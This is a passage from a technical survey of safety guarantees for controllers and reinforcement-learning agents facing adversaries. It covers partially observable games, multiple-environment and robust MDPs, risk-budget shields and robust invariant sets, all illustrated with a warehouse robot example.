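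Limiting the controller's memory can also reduce the computation needed. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a defender and an attacker who both see the state imperfectly. Each uses a controller with a fixed number of memory states, and the attacker knows the defender's policy. The method first looks for controllers that satisfy a temporal formula with positive probability, then tries to raise that probability.

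If the search fails, a defender with more memory might still succeed, just as the dock robot needs two memory states. The researchers therefore also let the defender's controller add memory states. Limiting the attacker's memory matters less for almost-sure safety, since a random attacker needs only one memory state to show that a policy is unsafe. For a guarantee below probability one, an attacker with more memory might raise the probability of failure above what the method accounts for.

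Partial observation can also make randomness necessary for reaching a goal, though safety still needs none. In an example by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, the opponent secretly picks one of two states that look alike, and the controller must choose the matching action. The controller can succeed with probability one only by tossing a coin, as in the left-or-right snowball game, even though the players here take turns.

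### A shield that tracks knowledge

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) builds the knowledge construction into a shield. A *state estimator* tracks the possible states, and the shield permits an action only if every knowledge set that could follow is winning.

They tested it on six grid tasks, in which agents had to reach a goal, avoid other robots, or collect and deliver rocks. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks for an agent trained for 5,000 episodes with a standard learning algorithm. Each episode can have at most one violation.

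| Training method | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents in the last two rows used the shield for their first 1,000 episodes. In the last row, the experimenters then applied the shield with decreasing probability, and the agent learned to imitate most of the shield's choices. Five violations still rule out almost-sure safety, but this result may be good enough when a violation is only a nuisance.

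Some agents received the list of possible states but no shield. The list often helped them learn faster, but it didn't make them safe, because they still had to discover which actions were dangerous by trying them.

In one task, a robot must reach a goal without meeting a pursuer that it often can't see. At one point the shield blocked two directions, and the robot scanned its surroundings instead, which can shrink the set of places where the pursuer might be. But avoiding the pursuer wasn't enough to get the robot to its goal. When it chose at random among the actions the shield permitted, it reached the goal only 8% of the time, compared with about 1% without a shield.

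Like the earlier shields, this one doesn't need probabilities, but its list of possible transitions must include every transition that can happen. If one is missing, the true state may not be in K, and the shield may then permit a fatal action. One sentence in the paper reverses this requirement, though the formal definition is correct.

### One secret choice at the start

Sometimes the controller sees the state but doesn't know which rules apply. In a *multiple-environment MDP*, the opponent secretly picks one of finitely many environments before the play starts and can't change it afterwards. The environments share the same states and actions, but their transitions may differ. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) includes examples such as a fixed password, an obstacle in an unknown position, and a system that several experts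 model differently.

Suppose a robot first sees a lamp, which is red in environment 1 and green in environment 2. In both environments, it then moves to state m, where it can take action a or action b. Action a is fatal in environment 1 and harmless in environment 2, and action b is the reverse.

A robot that takes action b after a red lamp and action a after a green one is safe in both environments. It has to remember the colour, because m looks the same either way. But if the opponent could switch environments after the robot had seen the lamp, the robot couldn't tell from the colour which action was fatal, and no policy would be safe. A proof for a fixed environment therefore doesn't cover an opponent who can switch later.

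The controller's knowledge is now a set of environments. Whenever the controller sees a transition, it can rule out every environment in which that transition is impossible. The set never grows, which Suilen calls *monotonic information gain*. The dock robot lacks this property, since waiting can take its knowledge from {x} to {x, y}.

This also reduces the number of cases. With 1,000 states and ten environments, there are 1,023,000 pairs of a state and a non-empty set of environments. An ordinary game of partial observation could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 knowledge sets if its 1,000 states all looked alike.

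Chatterjee and colleagues, in the 2025 work that contains the two card games, give a recursive algorithm for almost-sure safety in these models. A transition is *revealing* if it is possible in some of the remaining environments but not in all. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each revealing transition, find the environments in which it is possible. Run the whole algorithm again from the state it leads to, with only those environments.
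2. If the controller can stay safe from there, redirect the transition to a new state marked "won". Otherwise, redirect it to one marked "lost", which counts as bad.
3. Merge the environments into one model, in which an action can lead to any state that it could lead to in any of them.
4. Run the backward algorithm on the merged model, treating chance as an opponent.

With only one environment, no transition is revealing, so the algorithm goes straight to the last step.

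In the lamp example, the robot can see red only in environment 1. The recursive call for that environment shows that the robot can continue to m and take b, so the algorithm redirects the red transition to "won". It does the same for green, because in environment 2 the robot can take a. In the merged model, the start state leads only to "won", so the robot can stay safe from the start. It could not if it began at m with both environments possible, since either action might be fatal.

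Merging is valid because all the environments remain possible until a revealing transition happens. Until then, the controller can't adapt to the environment it is in, so it needs an action that is safe in every environment.

Each recursive call involves at least one environment fewer, so the calls are never nested more deeply than the number of environments. A program can discard each result and recompute it later, which keeps its memory use polynomial. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as Suilen had already shown in 2024. If the program stores its results instead, its running time is at most proportional to

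|Q|² × |A| × 2^|E|,

where Q is the set of states, A the set of actions and E the set of environments. The time is exponential only in the number of environments. For five environments the last factor is 32, and for twenty it is about a million.

Because only the supports matter, ten warehouse models that differ only in how often the brake slips count as one environment.

Van der Vegt and colleagues say that multiple-environment MDPs are a special case of POMDPs, while Chatterjee and colleagues object that a POMDP can't express the opponent's choice of environment. The distinction doesn't matter for almost-sure safety, because if a modeller gives each environment an equal chance, the average probability of safety is 1 only if the probability is 1 in every environment.

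The distinction does matter for weaker guarantees. Suppose the robot reaches m without seeing the lamp. As at the two-lane junction, a coin toss guarantees survival with probability ½, while a fixed action guarantees nothing. In a POMDP that gives each environment an equal chance, the robot already survives with probability ½ by taking a fixed action, so the coin appears to have no benefit.

### Teams that randomise privately

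A controller may consist of several robots that can't communicate while they work. In the team games that Brice and colleagues study, every robot sees the current state but makes its own random choices, which neither its teammates nor the opponent can see.

| Objective, almost-sure or limit-sure | Shared randomness | Private randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a bad set | polynomial time | polynomial time |
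| Reach a goal | polynomial time | NP-complete |

A problem is *NP-complete* if it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The safety problem stays easy because the team doesn't need randomness, so a planner can solve the game as if the team were a single controller.

To reach a goal, a team may have to be unpredictable. If two robots each randomise over a set of actions, every pair of actions from the two sets can occur. To exclude a dangerous pair, the planner must remove one of its actions from a robot's set, which may make the team too predictable. If each robot has ten actions, there are about a million (1,023 × 1,023) combinations of sets in a single state. The problem is NP-hard even for two robots and one opponent.

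The hardness proof for almost-sure reaching also applies to limit-sure reaching, because in the games it uses, the team can either win with probability one or guarantee at most ¾. Later work by Brice and colleagues shows that the limit-sure problem is in NP. Their algorithm guesses how fast each action's probability should shrink as the permitted error goes to zero. At the guarded door, for example, the probability of failure in a round shrinks like ε², while the probability of success shrinks only like ε.

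These results assume that all the robots see the same state. Suppose one robot sees the lamp but only its teammate can act at m. Together they have enough information to stay safe, but the teammate can't act on what the first robot sees unless they communicate. A planner that tracks only the team's combined knowledge would wrongly classify the situation as safe. As Brice and colleagues note, planning for robots with separate observations is NEXP-complete even over a limited number of steps, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

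### When the opponent corrupts the observations

An attacker who alters sensor readings can make more states look alike. Suppose the two docks have signs that say "west" and "east". If the attacker can change the robot's reading at will, either reading could come from either dock, so the robot can't use the signs to tell the docks apart.

The knowledge construction handles falsified readings by counting a state as possible if the attacker could have turned that state's true reading into the one received. The controller can learn more when the attacker's powers are limited. For example, if the attacker can falsify only one reading in total, a robot that stays still and reads the sign three times can trust the majority. It can then track its position from its own movements.

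*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) considers systems in which a monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler, trusted one when it detects danger. Earlier work measured how often such a monitor fails and derived a limit on the risk over a fixed period. That limit may not hold under attack, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the measured failure rates. If a monitor misses one danger in a hundred at random, three independent checks will all miss the same danger only one time in a million, but an attacker who controls the readings may be able to defeat all three. The trusted controller can't help if the attacker prevents the switch, so the paper examines whether the monitor can evaluate its switching rule when the measurements are corrupted.

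*GUARDIAN* (2026) gives a certified method for systems that estimate their state with a neural network, for example from camera images. It assumes that the attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε. At every step, it does the following:

1. It forms the set of all true observations that the attacker could have turned into the one received.
2. A verification program computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over this whole set.
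3. It widens these bounds by the network's maximum error on unaltered observations. The result is a set that must contain the true state.
4. It lets the proposed action through only if the worst next state, over all the possible current states and all permitted disturbances, still has a non-negative safety value. Otherwise, it uses a fallback action chosen for safety.

The safety value is a number for each state, and it is negative if the system can't guarantee safety from that state. At the docks, x and y are each safe if the robot's position is known, but a robot that might be at either has no safe way to drive. Safety values therefore have to account for measurement uncertainty, as they do in *GUARDIAN*.

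The set in the third step comes from the current observation alone, so it may include states that earlier observations had ruled out. This can make the system more cautious than a full knowledge construction would.

The guarantee also depends on the two error limits. A small ε covers slight changes to every pixel of an image, but not a sticker that turns a few white pixels black. If the network's error on some unaltered image exceeds the assumed maximum, the true state may lie outside the computed set even without an attack.

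## Uncertain probabilities and guarantees below one

An engineer who measures how often a brake slips gets a range of plausible values. A *robust MDP* represents the whole range with a set P(s, a) of probability distributions over next states for each state s and action a. At every step, the controller picks an action, the opponent sees it and picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

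In the warehouse, P(s2, brake) might contain every distribution in which the brake fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The driver can be modelled the same way. At o1, the robot's only action is to wait, and the probability that the driver pushes can be anything from 0 to 1. A robust MDP can therefore represent both an opponent's decisions and an engineer's uncertainty about the exact probabilities.

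Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey the model in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and explain that the strength of the opponent, which most papers call "nature", depends on two modelling choices. The first is whether the sets of possible probabilities are independent of each other, which most papers call *rectangular*, or linked, as when one damp floor affects both brakes. The second is whether the opponent can choose new probabilities at every step or must fix them all at the start.

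For almost-sure safety, these choices affect the winning region only if the sets are linked and the opponent must fix its choice at the start. The controller can then learn at one state what is dangerous at another, as the robot did from the coloured lamp. The rest of this section assumes independent sets.

### One test per state

The opponent now has infinitely many moves, because a range contains infinitely many probabilities, so an algorithm can't try them one by one. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, replace the list of moves with a yes-or-no test. For a state s and a set of states B, the test is:

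force(s, B) is true if, for every action a, some δ in P(s, a) has δ(B) > 0.

A state s passes the test if, whatever the controller does at s, the opponent can make the probability of entering B at the next step positive. The algorithm starts with B equal to the bad set, adds every state that passes the test, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is the opponent's *positive attractor*, which plays the same role as the set D in the earlier backward algorithm.

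In the warehouse, the attractor again consists of b, s2 and o2. All other states form the winning region, because at each of them the controller has an action that gives the attractor probability zero under every distribution in the set.

Inside the attractor, the opponent can fix one distribution for each state and action so that, whatever the controller does, the next state has a positive probability of belonging to an earlier round. There are finitely many of these distributions, so this probability is at least some positive number q. With n states, the opponent therefore reaches the bad set with probability at least qⁿ. As in the earlier games, the controller can bring the probability of safety arbitrarily close to one only from states where it can make it exactly one.

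Each round tests at most |S| states, and every round except the last adds at least one, so the algorithm needs at most about |S|² tests. Asadi and colleagues also give fast ways to run the test for common sets of distributions, such as all those within a given distance of an estimate.

An older approach turns the robust MDP into an ordinary stochastic game by giving the opponent one action for each corner of each set, since mixtures of the corners produce every other distribution. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. For example, if an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, then at each corner ten of the probabilities are 0.06 and the other ten are 0.04, which gives 184,756 corners. The test needs only the largest total probability that the opponent can give to B, which takes a few additions to compute.

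Asadi and colleagues compared their method with an older one based on this conversion. The benchmarks were slippery grids of up to 80 × 80 cells and standard models with up to 10,000 states, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. Their method solved 426 of 432 instances and the older one solved 81. But 144 of the instances used a round uncertainty set, which has no corners and which the older method can't handle. On the other 288, their method solved 283 and the older one solved 81. On the instances that both solved, their method took about 0.1 seconds on average and the older one took about 6.

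These experiments tested whether the controller could reach a goal with probability one, which requires computing attractors repeatedly. Safety requires computing only one attractor, so it should be easier. The older program also computes a long-run average reward, which is unnecessary for this test, so some of its extra time was to be expected.

### Why zero matters more than width

Almost-sure safety depends only on which transitions are possible, so the width of a probability range makes little difference. Braking is unsafe even if its failure probability lies anywhere from zero to one in a billion, because the opponent can pick a positive value. It is safe only if the range contains only zero.

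Safety therefore depends on whether the upper end of the range is zero, while progress depends on whether the lower end is zero. Suppose a stiff door opens with a probability between 0.001 and 0.999 each time the robot pushes it. A robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability one. If the range is instead 0 to 0.002, the opponent can pick 0 every time so that the door never opens, even though this range is much narrower.

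If a transition's probability range begins at zero and ends above it, the opponent can use the transition to cause harm and withhold it when the controller needs it. Some methods rule out such ranges by assuming that every distribution in a set has the same support. According to *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), the closest earlier work on temporal logic made this assumption and only approximated the probabilities. The paper's method computes them exactly, using the almost-sure algorithm as a subroutine.

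### What samples cannot establish

Tests that find no failures still leave a range of possible failure probabilities, from zero up to some small positive number. Suppose an engineer tests 10,000 retreats from s1 and sees no collision. If the true failure probability were 0.0003, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions, since 0.9997 to the power 10,000 is about 0.05. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.0003, but can't say that it is zero.

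If the failure probability is 0.0003, another 10,000 retreats have a 95% chance of including at least one collision, and another 100,000 are nearly certain to include one. A larger test lowers the upper end of the range but never brings it to zero.

If the engineer builds a robust MDP from data alone, its winning region is empty. Nobody has seen the robot collide while holding in the bay, but the data do not rule out a small positive probability of a collision. The same is true of every other action, so the first round of the algorithm adds every state to the attractor.

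The engineer has to widen each range for all of them to be correct at once. A model with 225 states and five actions has 253,125 possible transitions. With the ranges that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, an overall confidence of 95% raises the upper end for a transition never seen in 10,000 trials to about 0.0016.

They describe a common workaround, which is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the engineer assumes a minimum of 0.001 and the data show with enough confidence that the observed next states have a combined probability above 0.999, then no other next state is possible, because it would bring the total above 1. For a single action that always leads to the same state, this takes about 3,700 trials at their 95% confidence level. But if a transition is much rarer than the assumed minimum, it probably won't occur in the trials, and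 the engineer will wrongly conclude that it is impossible.

Knowledge of the support must therefore come from a source other than the samples. For example, a mechanical stop may prevent a wheel from turning too far, or a program may have no instruction that opens a certain valve. Such claims can be wrong too, but an engineer can check them by inspecting the design.

### Requiring a probability below one

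When certainty is out of reach, a designer can choose an acceptable risk p and require

P≥1−p[G ¬bad] against every opponent.

Let v(s) be the highest probability of permanent safety that the controller can guarantee from s. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

v(s) = max over a of min over δ in P(s, a) of Σₜ δ(t) v(t),

with v(b) = 0. The equation can have several solutions. For example, v = 0 everywhere always satisfies it. The correct solution is the largest.

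With the original brake probabilities, the warehouse gives:

- v(s0) = 1, because the robot can hold.
- v(s1) = 1, because it can retreat to s0, and so v(o1) = 1 as well.
- v(s2) = 0.9 × v(s0) + 0.1 × v(b) = 0.9.
- v(o2) = min(v(s0), v(s2)) = 0.9, because the driver can push.

Exact probabilities matter for guarantees below one. If the brake at s2 can fail with a probability of up to 0.2, both v(s2) and v(o2) fall to 0.8. A requirement of 0.85 would then not be met at o2, although the almost-sure winning region hasn't changed.

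The probability of staying safe also depends on the opponent's choices. A robot that starts at o2 and then holds in the bay stays safe with probability 0.95 against the random driver, but only 0.9 against one who always pushes. A designer who required 0.92 against every driver but tested only against the random one would wrongly approve this robot.

The usual way to solve the equation is *value iteration*. It starts with v = 1 at every state outside the bad set and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. For safety, the values approach the answer from above, so a program that stops early overestimates the probability of staying safe. Suppose the robot has to go right at every visit to the bay. After 30 rounds, the program gives the bay a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but the correct value is zero.

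*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Chatterjee, 2008) presents a method for games with simultaneous moves that approaches the value from below. It produces a series of controller policies with increasingly strong guarantees, each of which is valid even if the program stops there. Running it alongside value iteration gives lower and upper bounds on the true value. The method may never finish, because the optimal policy can require irrational probabilities.

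Thresholds also make the problem harder in theory. For an MDP with known probabilities, linear programming finds the values in polynomial time. For a turn-based stochastic game, deciding whether the controller can exceed a given probability is in both NP and co-NP. A memoryless controller policy proves a yes answer and a memoryless opponent policy proves a no answer, and either proof can be checked by solving the MDP that remains for the other player. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these policies. Since a robust MDP can describe a driver as a probability between 0 and 1, its threshold problem is at least as hard. For simultaneous moves, the best bound that de Alfaro and colleagues report is PSPACE.

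### Guarantees for a limited time

Lowering the required probability doesn't solve the problem of unseen transitions. Suppose holding in the bay could cause a collision with probability up to 0.0003 per step. An opponent who always picks 0.0003 eventually causes a collision with probability one, so the controller can't guarantee any positive probability of permanent safety.

A mission of limited length avoids this. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of 0.0003 per step adds up to about 26%. To keep the total below 5%, the engineer needs a bound of about 0.00005 per step. Establishing that bound for just one action takes about 58,000 trials without a failure.

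A finite mission also simplifies the computation. After h rounds, value iteration gives exactly the highest probability of staying safe for h steps that the controller can guarantee, though the same value can overstate the probability of staying safe forever. If the opponent has a finite list of actions, the running time is proportional to h times the size of the model.

But the end time can make a dangerous action look harmless. If a robot in the bay goes right with two steps left, the computed risk is zero because the earliest possible collision is at the third step. If the robot will still be in the aisle when the mission ends, the designer should count s2 as bad at the final step or let the mission run until the robot is back in the bay.

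### A shield with a risk budget

For almost-sure safety, a shield needs only a list of permitted actions for each state. With a positive risk limit, it must also track how much risk remains. Suppose the risk limit p is 0.15 and the driver always pushes. One trip through the narrow aisle has a risk of 0.1, which is within the limit, but two trips have a total risk of 0.19, which exceeds it. The robot is in the same state before both trips, so a list based only on the state can't permit the first trip and forbid the second.

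*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* describes an older shield that compares each action's risk with the lowest risk then available and blocks the action if the ratio is too large. This limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this older shield can violate a required safety level, and introduce one that tracks the remaining risk. Their shield needs exact transition probabilities, and the 2026 work on robust shielding extends it to sets of probabilities.

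The robust shield works as follows:

1. For each state s, compute β(s), an upper bound on the worst-case risk if the controller acts as safely as possible from s onwards. It is 1 in the bad set.
2. Check that β(start) ≤ p, and give the agent an initial *violation budget* y = p.
3. At each step, let the agent propose an action and a new budget v(t) for every possible next state t. Each v(t) must be between β(t) and 1. The agent may also randomise over such proposals.
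4. Work out the expected next budget under the worst distributions that the opponent could pick. Allow the proposal only if this is at most y.
5. When the next state t is known, replace y with v(t).

In the warehouse, β is 0 at s0, o1 and s1, and 0.1 at o2 and s2. A robot in the bay with a budget of y = 0.15 may go right and keep all 0.15 at o2. If the driver stays calm, the robot returns to the bay with its budget unchanged.

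If the driver pushes, the robot reaches s2 with 0.15 and has to brake. A collision has a budget of 1, so the budget v(s0) after a successful stop must satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v(s0) ≤ 0.15.

The robot therefore returns to the bay with a remaining risk allowance of about 0.056. This is less than the 0.1 it needs at o2, so it can't go right again with certainty. But it may go right with a probability of up to 0.056 / 0.1, or 5/9, and otherwise hold. If it uses 5/9 and the driver pushes again, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.15, exactly the limit.

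If the uncertain brake can fail with probability up to 0.2, then β(o2) becomes 0.2. A robot with a budget of 0.15 may then go right with probability at most 0.75, even on its first trip.

### Why the budget works, and what it costs

The *soundness* theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues states that every policy that follows the shield stays safe with probability at least 1 − p, whatever distributions the opponent picks. This holds because the budget starts at p, its expected value never rises, it is never negative, and it equals 1 after a violation. The probability of a violation by any given step is therefore at most p, however long the play continues. The shield also always allows at least one action, because the budget is always at least β(s), which is enough for the safest action.

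The second theorem concerns *optimality*. If β is exact, the shield doesn't reduce the reward that a safe agent can achieve. For every safe policy, some policy that follows the shield earns at least as much against every opponent. If β is too high by at most e, the loss is at most 2Bε, where B bounds the total reward and

ε = e / (e + p − β(start)).

For example, if e is 0.001 and p exceeds β(start) by 0.049, then ε is 0.02 and the loss is at most 0.04B. The theorem requires p to exceed β(start). If the shield uses a simplified model, the theorem also requires the simplified history to determine the real one.

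Value iteration that starts from zero risk approaches the true risk from below, so it can underestimate β, which would break the soundness proof. The 2025 version therefore uses newer variants of value iteration that compute a valid upper bound. If p = 0, every budget stays at zero and the shield is almost the same as the probability-one shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

The agent can't search through every possible set of budgets during training. In the program, the learning algorithm picks at most two actions and the probability of each. The shield then raises β by the same amount at every next state, as far as the budget allows. This is safe but may leave some of the permitted risk unused.

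### Learning the ranges from data

To use the shield on an unknown system, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first sample every action in every state of a simulator. They turn the counts into probability ranges and compute β for the resulting robust MDP before training the agent. In their experiments, the confidence that all the ranges are correct at once is 95%. The theorem guarantees that the agent is safe with probability at least 1 − p from the start of training, but only if all the ranges are correct.

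The alternative is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose an engineer tests the brake at s2 ten times. If it really fails one time in ten, the engineer has a 35% chance of seeing no failures. A shield built on the observed frequency would then assign the narrow aisle zero risk and let the robot use it without limit. After the same ten tests, the interval method gives an upper bound of about 0.31 on the failure probability. With p = 0.15, the robot could go right with probability at most about one half.

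The team compared both kinds of shield on six tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action:

| Task | Safety rule | States in the shield's model | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast setting at most 50 times | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, variant | keep a danger level at 20 or below | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb | never enter a bomb cell | 225 | 0.5 |
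| Colour bomb, timed rule | reach a medic within 10 steps of a bomb and stay there for another step | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | never meet the ghost | 4,624 | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | never meet the ghost | 4,624 | 0.5 |

The robust shields met the required probability wherever the team could build them. With too few samples, as in slippery Pac-Man, the ranges were so wide that β(start) exceeded p and there was no shield to test. With slightly more samples, the agents were far safer than required and earned less reward. As the samples increased further, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities.

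The shields built on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man, but with small and moderate samples they frequently fell below the required safety level.

Four of the six requirements were only 0.5, but a real collision rule would need near-certainty. The tests were also too small to confirm the strictest requirement. Each result averages 15 episodes from each of three training runs, and an agent that is safe with probability 0.95 per episode would complete all 45 without a violation about one time in ten. The case for the robust shield at 0.99 therefore depends mainly on the theorem. All the versions without exact probabilities still had outside information, either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each.

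### Limits on expected cost

A risk threshold is a limit on expected cost, where the first entry into the bad set has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. From this and standard results, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that when all the probabilities are known and the reward meets mild conditions, some optimal safe policy chooses randomly, once at the start, between at most two deterministic policies. The deterministic policies may use the automaton's memory.

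Suppose p = 0.05 and the robot earns a reward for using the narrow aisle. It could toss a fair coin, go right once on heads, and never go right on tails. Against a driver who pushes, the overall risk is 0.05. But after heads the risk is 0.1, so a worker who knows the coin landed heads has reason to object.

Other costs, such as wear or distance from a safe position, can build up gradually. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies limits on such costs in episodes of fixed length. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit against every opponent policy.

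The worst opponent for the reward may not be the worst for the cost. At a crossing, a driver could park across the aisle, which makes the robot late, or pull out suddenly, which risks a collision, but can't do both at once. The standard method combines reward and cost into one weighted score, so it considers only the opponent that is worst for that score. With that opponent, the cost may stay within its limit even though another opponent would push it over.

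Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large penalty only if the expected cost exceeds the limit. A policy that satisfies the limit against every opponent never incurs the penalty, so the opponent can only reduce the policy's reward. A policy that some opponent can push over the limit gets a very low score if the penalty is large enough.

Because the agent has to learn how the system behaves, it may break the limit during training. Under the researchers' assumptions, the total excess over T episodes grows more slowly than T with high probability, so the average excess tends to zero. The total can still grow indefinitely. If it grew like the square root of T, it could reach 100 units after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 units after a million. The bound on the total also grows exponentially with episode length. The researchers leave a guarantee of zero violation to future work.

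They tested the method on two simulated control tasks with an opponent that disturbed the motion. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole without straying too far from the centre, with a cost limit of 30 per episode. The agent approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the limit. A similar agent without a cost limit exceeded 30 from about episode 1,000. In the second task, keeping a pendulum upright, the agent without a limit earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range.

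These results show that the penalty changed the agent's behaviour, but not how the method compares with others that enforce a cost limit. The only method it was tested against had no such limit.

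## Continuous states and continuous time

The warehouse model has six states, but a real robot's position and speed, and the pushes that disturb it, can take any value in a range. In finite models, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety are equivalent because every finite history that can occur has positive probability. But in a continuous model, a single history usually has probability zero.

### When a failure is possible but has probability zero

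Suppose a robot drives along a lane two metres wide. Let x be its sideways distance from the centre line in metres, so that it is safe while |x| ≤ 1. At each step the controller aims for a position u, and the robot ends up at

x′ = u + w,

where w is a random error.

Suppose the controller always aims for the centre, w is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and there is a nail at exactly x = 0.3. Each step has probability zero of landing on the nail, and a play has only countably many steps, so the robot avoids the nail with probability one. It isn't surely safe, because an error of exactly 0.3 can occur.

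Two methods that work for finite games fail in the lane. Letting the opponent choose the random outcomes doesn't change which policies are safe in a finite game, but it does in the lane, because an opponent who chooses w can put the robot on the nail at the first step. Testing a policy against an opponent who moves at random also no longer reveals every unsafe policy, because a random choice from a continuous range almost never equals 0.3.

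Limit-sure and almost-sure safety can also differ. If a robot must set off at a speed v in (0, 1] and crashes with probability v, it can make the risk arbitrarily small but never zero.

Sure and almost-sure safety differ for the nail because it is a single point. Suppose instead that the bad set is *open*, meaning it contains a small region around each of its points, that the next state and the policy vary continuously, and that the noise gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of each value it can take. If one sequence of errors then leads into the bad set, all sufficiently similar sequences do too, and together they have positive probability. Sure and almost-sure safety are therefore equivalent again. The set |x| > 1 is open, so leaving the lane fits this case.

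### Noise without a limit

Without the nail, the robot that aims for the centre is safe forever if |w| never exceeds 0.5. Engineers more often model errors with a Gaussian distribution, which gives positive probability to errors of every size.

| Error w | Chance of leaving the lane in one step | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
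| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | almost exactly 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, no policy does better than aiming for the centre, which minimises the risk at each step. Every policy therefore has at least this risk at every step and eventually fails with probability one. With a standard deviation of 0.2, aiming 20 centimetres to one side raises the risk per step to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

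The verdict depends on errors too rare for almost anyone to observe. If the engineer truncates the Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2 at one metre, the robot becomes surely safe, although the cut removes less than a millionth of the probability. Samples can't establish that such errors are impossible, just as they can't rule out unseen transitions in a finite model.

With unbounded noise, a designer can still maximise the probability of staying safe for a limited time. In 2011, Kamgarpour and colleagues studied games in which the controller maximises this probability against a worst-case opponent. If an opponent can shift the lane robot by up to 0.2 metres after seeing u, the controller should still aim for the centre, and the opponent should always shift by the full amount. The probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps then falls from 0.9994 to about 0.97.

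### Robust invariant sets

To guarantee permanent safety, engineers usually assume that disturbances have a known limit. They then look for a *robust invariant set*. This set contains no bad states, and from every state in it the controller can keep the next state in the set, whatever disturbance occurs. For a fixed policy, such a set is an inductive invariant. The union of all robust invariant sets is the *maximal* robust invariant set, which is the continuous form of the winning region.

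Suppose the lane runs along a ridge, so that the robot's distance from the centre doubles at each step unless it steers:

x′ = 2x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5.

The opponent chooses d after seeing u. The maximal robust invariant set is |x| ≤ 0.5. From x = 0.5, the robot can steer fully towards the centre, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the push then moves it by at most 0.5. From x = 0.51, the same steering and the worst push lead to 0.52, then 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82, and the robot leaves the lane at the sixth step.

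Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, stress the difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe. At x = 0.51 the robot is almost half a metre from the edge of the lane, but an opponent can already force it out. The smaller set |x| ≤ 0.4 isn't invariant either, because a push can take the robot from the centre to 0.5.

The backward algorithm never finishes here, because it lowers the limit on |x| from 1 to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5 without reaching it. Every set it computes along the way includes states from which safety cannot be guaranteed.

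### The game value

A numerical value can describe the same set. Let g(x) be a *margin*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in the bad set. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs over the whole play if the controller plays as well as possible and the opponent does its worst. With f(x, u, d) as the next state, it satisfies the *Isaacs equation*:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

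The first term is the current margin, and the second is the worst margin from the next step onwards. The maximal robust invariant set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0 (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*).

In continuous time, a partial differential equation takes the place of this one, and simple cases have a formula. Suppose a robot is p metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. It can accelerate in either direction by up to 2 m/s², and an opponent can push it by up to 0.5 m/s². It can therefore count on slowing down by 1.5 m/s², which takes v²/3 metres to stop it, so

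V = p − v²/3.

When the robot is moving at 3 m/s and is 2.5 metres from the wall, V is −0.5, and the opponent can force a collision. Without the opponent, the robot could stop in 2.25 metres, so a safe set computed without disturbances would include this state.

Most systems have no such formula, and the usual numerical method stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion points. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables, whereas a walking robot can have 36.

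### Learning the value and the opponent

For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. DeepReach, an earlier method, trains a network to satisfy the differential equation. MADR adds simulated games to this training:

1. Pick a random state and time.
2. Simulate many random input sequences for the controller. The opponent uses the action that the current network rates as worst for the controller. Keep the best result.
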